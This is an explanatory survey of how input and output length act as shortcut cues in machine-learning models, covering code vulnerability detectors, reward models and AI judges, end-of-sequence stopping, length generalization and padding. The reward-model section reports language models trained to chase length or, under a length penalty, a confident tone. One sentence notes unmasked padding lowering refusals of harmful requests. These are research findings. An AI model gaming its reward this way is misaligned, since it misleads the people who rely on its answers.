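*Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates this cue in models that estimate how likely a function (a self-contained block of program code) is to contain a security flaw. In the training set of PrimeVul, a public collection of such functions, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are flawed, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Ranking the test functions by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.813, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed function ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. CodeBERT, a language model for code that Bian and colleagues trained on the task, reached 0.836.

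PrimeVul also has many functions in two versions, before and after a programmer repaired them. Repairs usually add code, such as a missing check, and 81% of those in the training set made the function longer. A model that relies on length will therefore tend to rate the repaired version as more dangerous. CodeBERT rated the flawed version as more dangerous in only 41.9% of test pairs, and in 25.8% of those where the repair lengthened the function by more than 15%.

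Bian and colleagues then took 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer and made the flawed version the longer one by inserting comments from unrelated functions. Comments have no effect on what a program does. CodeBERT ranked the flawed version higher in 12% of these pairs before the change and 91% after it. For three other models, the figure rose from between 19% and 28% to between 59% and 89%. As a control, the researchers added identical comments to both versions, which preserved the difference in length, and all four models still wrongly ranked the repaired version higher in most pairs.

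The content of the filler matters too. When both versions were the same length, CodeBERT ranked 83% of pairs correctly with real comments as filler but only 28% with hyphens. But with every filler tested, padding nearly always raised an unrepaired function's score.

On another collection, BigVul, CodeBERT ranked 60.2% of pairs correctly. The share of flawed functions rises less steeply with length in BigVul, and its training set includes the repaired version of almost every flawed function as a sound example. Many long functions are therefore sound, which weakens length as a cue. When Bian and colleagues removed the repaired versions from the training data and made the link between length and flaws steeper, the figure fell to 45.3%.

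### Length learned from the examples in a prompt

A language model can learn to use length as a cue without any change to its weights, through *in-context learning*, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, wrote prompts with 16 examples, taking the eight longest inputs of one class and the eight shortest of the other. They measured accuracy for each class in six length ranges.

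Schoch and Ji tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, which did best on inputs about as long as the prompt's examples of the same class. As inputs got longer, accuracy fell for the class with short examples and rose for the other class. The effect generally appeared at around eight examples and grew with more. On HANS, an inference dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed the effect even when the classes differed by only about 3 tokens on average. Model size made no consistent difference among four models of one family, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Schoch and Ji expect the results to extend to larger models but did not test any.

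Examples in the prompt could also override a length bias from earlier training. Schoch and Ji trained Llama 3 on 200 examples with skewed lengths, then counteracted the bias by putting 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt. Examples with the opposite skew worked less well because the model then followed the new link between length and label.

### Longer options in multiple choice

In multiple-choice questions, the cue is the length of an option compared with the others. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave models a photograph of, say, a bird and four descriptions, one of which matched. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in four forms: all options long, all short, only the right one short, and only the right one long. These are the results for descriptions that do not name the species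 or breed:

| Photographs and model | All short | Only the right one short | All long | Only the right one long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GPT-4o | 62.8% | 45.2% | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| Birds, o4-mini | 66.0% | 44.3% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| Birds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 65.3% | 80.0% |
| Dogs, GPT-4o | 75.6% | 55.8% | 86.1% | 97.8% |
| Dogs, o4-mini | 73.6% | 46.9% | 86.1% | 96.7% |
| Dogs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2% | 57.5% | 68.1% | 86.9% |

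Atabuzzaman and colleagues measure the bias relative to questions with four long options, which overstates it because a short description of the right bird also gives the model less information. The first two columns make a better comparison, since the right option is short in both and only the wrong ones get longer. GPT-4o and o4-mini lost between 18 and 27 points when the wrong options were longer, even though the extra detail should have made those options easier to reject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12 points on dogs and nothing on birds, so the bias is not universal. Naming the species or breed in the options reduced the losses of GPT-4o and o4-mini to between 6 and 10 points.

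Smaller open models did much worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right bird 93.4% of the time when that bird's description was the only long one and 26.6% when it was the only short one. Blurring the photographs lowered these figures to 83.7% and 11.7%, which widened the gap slightly. The model still relied on length when the bird was harder to see.

Attempts to correct the model's choice afterwards mostly traded one error for another. Dividing the logarithm of each option's probability by its number of tokens raised accuracy from 26.6% to 41.9% when the right answer was short, but lowered it from 93.4% to 85.8% when the right answer was long. Another rule relied on the network's earlier layers, where Atabuzzaman and colleagues had found no preference for long options. It reached 45.5% on the short right answers but only 24.7% on the long ones, about what guessing among four options would give.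 It improved both only when the researchers told it whether the right option was the long or the short one, which nobody knows in practice.

### Reward models and AI judges

Developers also use models to grade other models' answers. An *AI judge* is a language model instructed to choose the better of two answers. A *reward model* is trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred, and it gives each new answer a score. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores. If people often preferred the longer answer, because it was more complete or merely looked thorough, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length itself. A language model trained on those scores will tend to write longer answers.

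Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a wordy version of the correct one of about 477. When choosing between a correct and a wrong answer, an older model did no better than chance if the correct answer was concise but was usually right if it was wordy, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalized correct answers for being wordy, sometimes scoring them below wrong ones.

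Fein and colleagues corrected both faults inside the trained models. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers $h$, from which it computes the score. They averaged these lists over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction $p$ that stands for wordiness, scaled to length 1. Then they removed that component from every answer:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

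This narrowed the gap in both kinds of model without lowering accuracy on the concise answers. The method works only to the extent that a single direction captures the cue. It had limited success with flattery, which seems to have a more complicated representation.

Two studies of whether AI judges favor longer answers appear to disagree. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge would declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found almost no correlation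 between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.011.

Some judges appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B has the strongest preference for length in Soumik's data but a correlation of 0.001 in Norman and colleagues' data, so the difference must come largely from the method. Norman and colleagues used natural answers, which differ in much besides length, and they limit their conclusion to one set of grading instructions. Soumik padded answers without changing their content, which is a better test for a shortcut, but the study includes only 50 padded pairs and none of the 2026 models. It is not yet known whether the newest judges still favour padding.

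Soumik also cut some answers short. All five judges then preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, as they should. Length and completeness usually go together in real answers, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures them separately for judges of answers about images. Its measure of length bias is

$$\text{accuracy when the right answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when the right answer is shorter}.$$

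It defines a bias towards more informative answers in the same way. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs, and the judges were over 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

Test sets of this kind need conflicting examples, and *BiasReducer* (2026) takes them from real votes. From 140,000 comparisons in which people chose between two chatbot answers, it keeps those where people preferred the shorter answer although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Formatting belongs in the test because it can be a stronger cue than length. In Soumik's study, four of the five judges were more biased towards formatted text than towards long text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects reward models for paragraph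 breaks, bold type and exclamation marks as well as length.

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open factual questions correctly. Neither happened at $\lambda = 0$, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues explain this by the correlation between cues: when length stops paying, training shifts to another property that the reward model favours, such as a confident tone. Ordinary tests of the reward model cannot reveal the shift, because it appears only in the answers that the language model produces after training. Lamparth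 and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule it out.

### When length is real evidence

Removing length as a cue from every task would be a mistake. Schoch and Ji point out that length helps to identify authors and detect deception. Whether to remove it from essay grading is less clear. Baillargeon and Lamontagne cite work by Jeon and Strube (2021) in which a language model used an essay's length to grade it. A longer essay may well contain a better-developed argument, so a model that grades by length will often be right.

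One way to decide whether length is a misleading cue is to change it and see whether the right answer should change too. Repeating three paragraphs makes an essay longer but no better, so if the grade rises, the model is relying on a cue such as length. Adding a good argument also makes the essay longer, but the grade should then rise because of the argument. It also helps to ask why length and the answer are linked. A writer's habitual sentence length helps distinguish that writer and is likely to persist in the next book. The entailed sentences in SNLI are short probably because of how crowd workers did one particular job, and SEA-NLI has the opposite pattern.

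In program code, length can be useful for one question and misleading for another. A long function has more room for mistakes, so length helps somewhat in choosing which of two unrelated functions to inspect first, but it doesn't show whether a repair worked. Bian and colleagues trained a detector that takes length as a separate input and compared its scores with and without the function's actual length. Without it, the share of repair pairs (the same function before and after a repair) ranked in the right order rose from 39.4% to 59.4%, while AUROC over all functions fell from 0.836 to 0.806.

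Comparing flawed and sound functions of nearly equal length shows how well a model can tell them apart without relying on length. Ranking by length scores 0.502 on this test, about the same as guessing, while CodeBERT scores 0.670. About half of CodeBERT's advantage over guessing disappears when length can't help.

#### Trouble with long inputs

A model can do poorly on long inputs without relying on length. CodeBERT receives only the first 510 tokens of a function. In PrimeVul's training set, 79% of the repairs to flawed functions of more than 4,000 tokens lie entirely beyond that point. In these cases the model receives the same text before and after the repair, so it can't rank the two versions correctly, whatever it has learned about length.

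Errors caused by a shortcut depend on whether the cue and the content suggest the same answer, which distinguishes them from errors caused by a general weakness, such as poor vision or spelling. In Schoch and Ji's experiments, accuracy fell with input length for one class and rose for the other, a pattern that difficulty with long inputs alone would not explain.

But lopsided errors can have other causes. Haroon also trained a model on an English fake-news corpus in which fake articles average 893 words and real ones 679. On a second English corpus, the model again gave nearly every article the same label. Haroon suggests that length contributed to this result too, but the model read only the first 256 tokens of each article. Articles in its training corpus averaged 1,127 tokens, so truncation probably removed most of the difference in length. Padding the articles without changing their content,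 as Bian and colleagues did with code, would test whether length played a part.

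## Output length: why a model stops too early or runs on

A model that writes text determines how long the text is. It can learn the typical lengths of its training outputs, just as a classifier can learn the typical input lengths for each class. When a new input needs a much longer or shorter output, the model may cut a correct answer short or continue after finishing it.

### How a model decides to stop

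A sequence-to-sequence Transformer has an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time. At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the input and on what it has written so far. The vocabulary includes an *end-of-sequence token*, or EOS, which follows the last real token of every training output. Generation ends when the decoder writes EOS, so the model learns when to stop from examples, the same way it learns to predict any other token.

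Let $h_t$ be the probability that the model emits EOS after $t$ tokens, given that it has got that far. The probability of an output of exactly $n$ tokens is then

$$P(n) = h_n \prod_{t<n} (1-h_t).$$

Suppose a model is trained to copy strings whose lengths are spread evenly from 31 to 40 tokens. It should stop once it has copied the whole input, but position also predicts when to stop. In the training data, EOS never comes before 31 tokens. It follows 10% of the outputs that reach 31 tokens, half of those that reach 39 and all of those that reach 40. Always stopping after 40 tokens would never cause a training error, but it would leave out the last 20 tokens of a 60-token string.

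Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested how learning to predict the end-of-sequence (EOS) token affects a model. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training outputs ended in EOS. At test time they blocked EOS in the models that had learned it and compared outputs of the correct length, so they could judge the content separately from the model's ability to stop in the right place.

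One of their tasks was SCAN, in which a model turns commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of up to 48 actions. The table gives the share of longer sequences that Transformers got exactly right:

| Longest training output | EOS allowed | EOS blocked at test time | Trained without EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 26 actions | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| 30 actions | 9% | 78% | 89% |
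| 36 actions | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With a limit of 36 actions, the Transformer could write every longer sequence correctly and failed only because it stopped too early. With a limit of 22, it also got some actions wrong.

Learning EOS harmed LSTMs more, an older type of network that keeps a running internal state. With the limit at 22, blocking EOS raised their accuracy only from 16% to 18%, while LSTMs trained without EOS reached 61%. Newman and colleagues found that the internal state hardly changed once EOS became the most likely token. An LSTM forced to continue then repeated its last action or wrote unrelated ones.

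In translation from German to English, blocking EOS also improved long outputs, but training without it did not consistently improve them further. Newman and colleagues suspect that sentences contain other signs of their length, which a model can learn even without EOS. Models trained without EOS are only a research tool, since someone has to set where their output ends.

### Translations that shrink or stretch

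Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, showed that training lengths can affect a model's outputs on both shorter and longer sequences. They first trained small Transformers to edit strings of 11 to 15 binary digits. A model trained to copy got every new string of those lengths right, but only 62.6% of shorter strings and none of those with 16 to 20 digits. A model trained to reverse strings got 84.4% right within the training range and none of the shorter or longer strings.

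For English-to-Czech translation, they sorted millions of sentence pairs by the number of tokens in the Czech sentence (1–10, 11–20 and so on up to 71–80) and trained a separate model on each group. Each model did best on test sentences whose translations were about as long as its training outputs. Models trained on long sentences did badly on short ones, which ought to be easier, and their translations were too long. For sentences with reference translations of at most 10 tokens, the model trained on 71–80 tokens produced output up to ten times as long as the reference. Models trained on short sentences produced translations that were too short.

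In one test sentence, a company does not collect its mail and closed its official headquarters in Žižkov more than six years ago. The model trained on examples of 1–10 tokens left out the place and the time. The model trained on examples of 51–60 tokens translated the sentence, then translated most of it again in slightly different words.

Long sentences might also be hard because words far apart depend on each other. To separate this effect from length itself, Variš and Bojar joined short sentence pairs into training examples of 51–60 tokens. Models trained on joined sentences of 11–20 or 21–30 tokens handled long test sentences about as well as a model trained on single long sentences. When the joined sentences had at most 10 tokens each, the model did worse than the one trained on single long sentences on test sentences of more than 40 tokens. Much of the trouble with long sentences therefore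 came from the length of the training outputs, but a model also needs some examples of dependencies between distant words.

The pattern was less clear when the training data was sorted by the length of the English sentence. This suggests that the length of the model's output matters more than the length of its input.

### Copying, flipping and reversing strings

A score for exact matches or overlap with a reference shows that an output is wrong but not how it went wrong. Zavoral and colleagues therefore went back to simple strings and recorded each kind of error separately.

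They trained Transformers with one layer and one *attention head*, the component that lets a model draw on other tokens when it processes the current one. The inputs were random strings of a's and b's, and there were three tasks:

- *copy*: write the string again
- *flip*: write b for every a and a for every b
- *reverse*: write the string backwards

Each training set had 28,000 pairs, with strings of either 21–30 or 31–40 symbols. Some models learned one task and others learned all three. The test sets had 2,000 pairs for each range of ten lengths.

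In a second version of each task, the model had to write a c after the result and then enough d's to bring the output to 70 tokens. The d's are *padding*, filler that brings sequences to a common length. Because the c now marked the end of the result and EOS always came after 70 tokens, the researchers could check whether early stopping had something to do with EOS in particular.

For the result, they recorded whether it was wrong, whether it was too short or too long, and whether it had a prefix error, meaning that neither the model's result nor the correct one is the beginning of the other. If the correct result is "abbab" and the model writes "abb", the result is wrong and too short but has no prefix error. For the padding, they recorded whether it was one c followed by d's, and whether the whole output was too short or too long.

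The models failed as soon as strings exceeded the training limit, and error rates quickly approached 100%. In copy and flip, the outputs were mostly correct but stopped too early. With padding, the models switched to c too early instead of emitting EOS, so the EOS token itself is not the cause. A lack of practice in writing long outputs is not the cause either, since these models had learned to write 70 tokens but had never written an a or b beyond the 40th.

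Models trained only to copy or only to flip made few or no errors on strings shorter than those in training, although they had to end the result at positions where no training result had ended. This ability mostly appeared after accuracy on the training lengths had levelled off. Without padding, models trained on all three tasks did much worse on short strings. They wrote the correct result but then kept adding a's and b's, usually starting with a few repeats of the last correct symbol. With padding, this error mostly disappeared except just below the shortest training length.

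**Reverse** did not generalize in either direction, although the models were perfect or nearly perfect within the training range. Even the beginnings of their answers to longer strings were wrong. In copying, output token $i$ always comes from input token $i$. In reversing a string of length $n$, it comes from input token

$$n - i + 1,$$

so a change in length changes the source of every token. The size of the model may also have played a part. RASP, a programming language that describes what Transformers can compute, suggests that reversing needs at least two layers, and these models had one. Zavoral and colleagues had not finished testing deeper models when they published.

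#### When two familiar lengths are incompatible

Short strings caused a different problem in the padded version. The models got the result right but then wrote too little padding. With training results of 31 to 40 tokens and a fixed total of 70, the padding had always been between 30 and 39 tokens long. A result of 10 tokens would need 60 tokens of padding. The longest familiar padding brings the output to only

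$$10 + 39 = 49$$

tokens, which is 21 short. No output can have both a familiar total length and a familiar amount of padding.

| Length of result | Padding needed for a total of 70 | Total if padding stops at 39 or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 70 |
| 30 | 40 | 69 |
| 20 | 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 60 | 49 |

The models tended to produce amounts of padding familiar from training, even when the output then missed the total length of 70. The problem began with very short strings and spread to longer ones during training, while the results themselves became more accurate. Some outputs stopped after only 5 to 15 tokens of padding, which matches neither pattern. The model can't satisfy both patterns because they require different lengths, but this conflict doesn't explain the very short outputs.

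Zavoral and colleagues conclude that the models learn both the task and structural statistics of the training data, such as the lengths of the result, the padding and the whole output. When the two conflict on an unfamiliar input, the models often follow the statistics. The researchers describe the models as "unwilling" rather than unable to write longer results.

The stronger evidence for this reading is the models' success on short strings, which shows that they had learned more than a fixed set of stopping positions. The correct beginnings of long results are weaker evidence, because they cover only positions where the models had been trained to write a's and b's. A model that had learned 40 separate rules, one for each position, would produce the same beginnings but could not continue correctly. Blocking EOS, c and d would show whether the models could write the rest. The paper proposes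 this test but reports no results from it. The SCAN results suggest that the outcome would depend on the task and the training lengths.

The padding is a better test in one respect, because writing another d takes no skill. A model that stops there must be following something it has learned about length. However, the two conflicting patterns are both structural, so the test can't show whether a model would follow structure over the task.

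### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

*Length generalization* means success on inputs longer than those in training. Whether it happens depends heavily on the task. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when it happens with C-RASP, a simple programming language related to RASP. A C-RASP program can count how many tokens so far satisfy some condition, and add and compare such counts. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, for example, it counts both and compares them, which works at any length. Their version can also use position, but only to refer to nearby tokens or to patterns that repeat at a fixed interval.

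They proved that if such a program exists for a task, an idealized learner will generalize once the training inputs are long enough. This learner picks the simplest Transformer, by a particular measure, that fits every input up to the training length. The proof does not guarantee that ordinary training will generalize.

Copying shows where the limit lies. If every symbol in a string is different, a Transformer can find its last written symbol in the input and write the one that came next. In a string of a's and b's this fails, because each symbol occurs many times with different successors. The model then has to keep its place by position, in a way that the restrictions rule out. Huang and colleagues proved that, under these restrictions, everything the second half of a sequence needs to know about the first fits into

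$$C \log N$$

bits, where $N$ is the length of each half and $C$ does not depend on it. Copying $N$ random a's and b's takes $N$ bits. At $N = 1{,}000$, the base-2 logarithm is only about 10, and the gap keeps widening, so no fixed $C$ is enough for every length.

The strings that Zavoral and colleagues used are therefore the difficult kind. But the theory predicts that a model will lose its place in the string, and their model copied correctly up to the longest length seen in training, then stopped. Stopping too early seems to be a separate failure that would need its own remedy, even in tasks the theory classes as easy.

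Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101–150 tokens. The models could copy the longer strings when all symbols differed but not when symbols repeated. The researchers also tried 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Models generalized on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four, one of which only requires telling whether the last symbol other than e is a b. The researchers chose the training settings partly by performance on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so these results show that generalization was possible but not that it was typical.

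*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division for regular languages in models trained on lengths of up to 200 and tested on lengths of up to 500. The division held across random seeds, which determine a model's initial weights.

#### How long the training inputs must be

The guarantee requires a "long enough" training length but doesn't specify it. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first estimates of the necessary length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) found computable limits for one-layer C-RASP programs and some two-layer ones.

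*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't extend to all programs with two or more layers, because no procedure can take the size of an unknown program and calculate a training length that guarantees generalization. The proof encodes equations in whole numbers as C-RASP programs. A procedure that always found a sufficient training length could also determine whether any such equation has a solution, which is known to be impossible.

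Real computers store numbers with fixed precision, and for Transformers with that restriction, Yang and colleagues did find a limit on the training length needed. This limit grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. Both results assume a perfect learner that sees every string up to the training length. They concern the hardest programs of a given size, so a particular simple task may need only much shorter strings.

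A larger model does not reliably solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers, but all failed at 20 digits. Longer training examples did help, and some models trained on 30 digits could add 60-digit numbers.

#### How robust success is

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories, including C-RASP, with what small Transformers learn. They trained the models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. For each task they tried 27 designs, combining three model sizes with nine *position encodings* (ways of giving a Transformer information about token positions), and trained each design from five random seeds. They counted a task as solved if at least one model scored 90% or more, after correction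 for guessing, at every input size.

C-RASP predicted 13 of 16 outcomes correctly, more than any other theory. Two of its three errors were on bracket-matching tasks with limited nesting, which every applicable theory predicted would be easy but no model solved at the larger sizes. The third was on a task that required finding an earlier occurrence of a token and reporting what followed it. C-RASP predicted this would be hard, but 5 of the 27 designs solved it.

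Success can be rare even when a prediction of success is correct. Of 135 models trained to match one type of bracket with unlimited nesting, only one seed of one design succeeded. A developer who trained one model would almost certainly have concluded that models do not generalize on this task.

### Position encodings and training formats that help

No single position encoding worked on every task in these experiments. Sinusoidal encodings, which represent positions by waves of different frequencies, worked for looking up an item by its number in a list. Relative encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, worked for finding an earlier occurrence of a token. The only success at unlimited bracket nesting used no position encoding. Altabaa and colleagues note that current theories do not explain these differences, so choosing an encoding for a new task remains largely trial and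 error.

Changes to the training examples can help too. A model with a separately learned encoding for each position can't properly use positions that were absent from its training data. Huang and colleagues therefore started each training input at a random position, so that short inputs covered the whole range. Joining short examples, as in the Czech translation experiments, trains the model on longer outputs. But when Variš and Bojar added a label for the length of the English sentence to every input in those experiments, the translation score fell from 19.1 to 16.7.

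Length generalization can also transfer between related tasks. In experiments on arithmetic, string editing and maze navigation, Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained models on short examples of a target task together with longer examples of a related one. The models then handled longer inputs in the target task. The benefit was greater where both tasks used the same attention heads, but so far this is only a correlation.

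### What carries over to large models

Results from a one-layer Transformer trained only on a's and b's are weak evidence about a model trained on much of the internet, which has seen texts of many lengths. Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models without step-by-step reasoning. On long inputs, these models failed to identify which of two symbols was more common, a task that small models learned and extended to longer inputs. The pretrained models did better than the small ones at checking whether a graph contains a given connection. When allowed to reason step by step, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, 128. Small models can therefore suggest what might go wrong in a large one, but confirming it requires testing the large model.

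*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) did this for copying. Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly, even with repeated symbols, but did worse when copying backwards. Under the theory, both directions are equally hard, so the difference probably comes from pretraining. When the researchers trained GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on strings of up to 100 symbols, it copied strings of 101 to 200 symbols perfectly in both directions if every symbol was different, but less accurately if symbols repeated. A model can thus reverse strings longer than those it was trained on, at least if the model is much larger and no symbols repeat.

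Veitsman and colleagues also asked the Llama and Qwen models to copy meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Almost all errors began after a token that was followed by different tokens in different places in the paragraph, as the theory would suggest. This result is not evidence about early stopping, because they looked only at copies of roughly the right length.

#### Learned limits on answer length

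There is more direct evidence that large models learn how long their outputs should be. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight leading models of the time for texts of up to 30,000 words and got no more than about 2,000. They suspected the examples that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, which rarely contain longer answers. To test this, they trained a model with 9 billion parameters on three versions of one such collection:

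| Longest answer in the training examples | Share of the collection kept | Longest answer the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The first version leaves out over a quarter of the examples, so it may differ from the others in more than length. The second and third differ by only about 3,400 examples out of 180,000, yet the longest answer doubled. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words, models wrote more than 10,000 words, so the earlier limit came from the training examples and not the architecture.

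The length a user requests affects when large models stop. *LIFEBench* (2025) varied only the length requested in a prompt and found that models gave the end-of-sequence (EOS) token a lower probability when they went on to write more, especially at shorter lengths. A learned limit is therefore one of several influences on when a model stops, and it matters most when a request goes beyond the training examples.

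#### More room, shorter answers

EOS causes a particularly clear failure in diffusion language models. These models start with a fixed number of empty positions and fill them in any order, rather than left to right, often starting where they are most confident. When an answer was shorter than the space, developers commonly filled the rest with EOS, so the late positions in the training data almost always contained EOS.

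*Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) showed the effect of this on LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA is most confident about the end-of-sequence token (EOS) at the far end of the output, so it fills those positions first. Each EOS makes another one just before it more likely, and the run spreads back towards the beginning. LLaDA wrote a correct short program when given 128 positions, but with 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with EOS.

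Their remedy is to use EOS only once, at the end of the answer, and fill the remaining places with a repeating cycle of seven padding tokens. They trained two copies of the base model on the same examples, changing only the padding, and gave each 1,024 places. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the copy trained with EOS as padding solved 0.9% and wrote 1.4 tokens on average, while the other solved 34.3% and wrote 286. The padding must therefore have caused the early stopping. *BackPlay* (2026) describes the same problem and a different remedy, in which the model has to predict at most the first 16 EOS tokens after an answer during training.

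Lowering the probability of EOS while the model writes its answer is less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that it often made models continue past the end of the answer, for instance by solving the same problem several times. The model still has to learn where an answer ends, and lowering the probability of EOS also makes it less likely to stop there.

A model can also run on because it gets stuck in a loop, which need not involve familiar lengths. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) examined 45,000 responses from three language models, with a limit of 65,536 tokens each. Only 31 responses reached the limit. In 25 of these, the last 4,096 tokens exactly repeated a shorter passage, and in four of the 25, that passage was a single token. Five long responses from one of the models also repeated themselves but stopped normally, so some loops end without a limit.

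## Padding, filler and other traces of how data were prepared

LLaDA learned to stop early because its training answers ended in padding that it had to predict. Most language models never predict padding, and developers intend it to have no effect. Padding is one of several traces that preparation leaves in data. Some of these traces mislead a model because they correlated with the right answer in training. Others do harm because of a software fault, or because the model meets something its training data lacked.

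### Padding that a language model should ignore

Software usually runs several prompts through a language model together, as a *batch*, because this is faster than running them one at a time. A batch is a rectangular table with one prompt in each row, so all rows must be the same length. If one prompt has 12 tokens and another has 140, the software adds 128 padding tokens to the shorter one.

The *attention mask* tells the model to ignore these tokens. The model draws on each token according to its attention weight. If token $j$ has the score $s_j$, this weight is

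$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The mask replaces every padding token's score with minus infinity, which makes the token's attention weight zero. Without the mask, padding tokens take attention away from the prompt. If all scores were equal, the 128 padding tokens in the example would get 128/140, or 91%, of the attention. Real scores differ, so the actual share depends on the model.

*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this goes wrong. If a programmer using a popular software library leaves out the mask, the model may treat padding as real input. Putting padding after the prompt instead of before it can also spoil the output, because a model that writes from left to right then has to continue from the padding. Himelstein and colleagues call such errors common, but their evidence is mostly discussions on a users' forum, so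 it is unclear how often the errors happen.

To measure the effect, they put up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt in tests of ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of up to 13 billion parameters, and set the mask so that the models treated them as real input. On 128 questions with reference answers, answer quality dropped sharply with four or more padding tokens in both Llama 2 models and an early Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. When asked whether it was human, the smaller Llama 2 model answered sensibly with up to four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight and wrote gibberish with 16. Newer Llama models were less affected. The Gemma models maintained their answer quality at every amount of padding, and some of their scores rose.

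The researchers also compared the models' activations (the numbers each layer computes) on 128 other prompts, with and without padding. The activations changed most in the two Llama 2 models and the two smallest Qwen models. These four were also among the models whose answers worsened most.

Padding affected social bias in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in a consistent direction. As padding increased, the model's answers showed less bias about age. Bias about physical appearance rose up to 16 padding tokens and then fell, at least in questions where the text gave too little information for an answer. One such question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The model chose the grandfather without padding, said the answer could not be determined from the text with one or two padding tokens, chose the grandfather again with four, and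 chose the grandson with 16. With a lot of unmasked padding, the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

These failures come from an engineering fault. Developers normally mask padding during training too, so the models had no chance to learn to associate padding with a particular answer. The erratic changes in bias also look more like a general disturbance than a learned rule. Correcting the mask fixes the problem without changing the training data.

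### How zero padding tells an image network where it is

Convolutional image networks use another kind of padding, and no mask excludes it from their computations. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. At the border, part of the filter extends beyond the image, so designers usually surround the image with zeros.

Suppose that every pixel of a 5×5 image is 1 and that a 3×3 filter adds up the nine values beneath it. The first grid below is the output, and the second is the result of applying the same filter again:

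$$\begin{pmatrix}4&6&6&6&4\\6&9&9&9&6\\6&9&9&9&6\\6&9&9&9&6\\4&6&6&6&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}25&40&45&40&25\\40&64&72&64&40\\45&72&81&72&45\\40&64&72&64&40\\25&40&45&40&25\end{pmatrix}$$

The first output already marks the edges and corners, even though the image is blank. After the second step, the centre also differs from the pixels around it. A filter that copies each pixel's left-hand neighbour would output 0 in the left-hand column and 1 elsewhere, which distinguishes left from right. If the padding repeated the border pixels instead of adding zeros, the first output would be 9 everywhere and contain no information about position.

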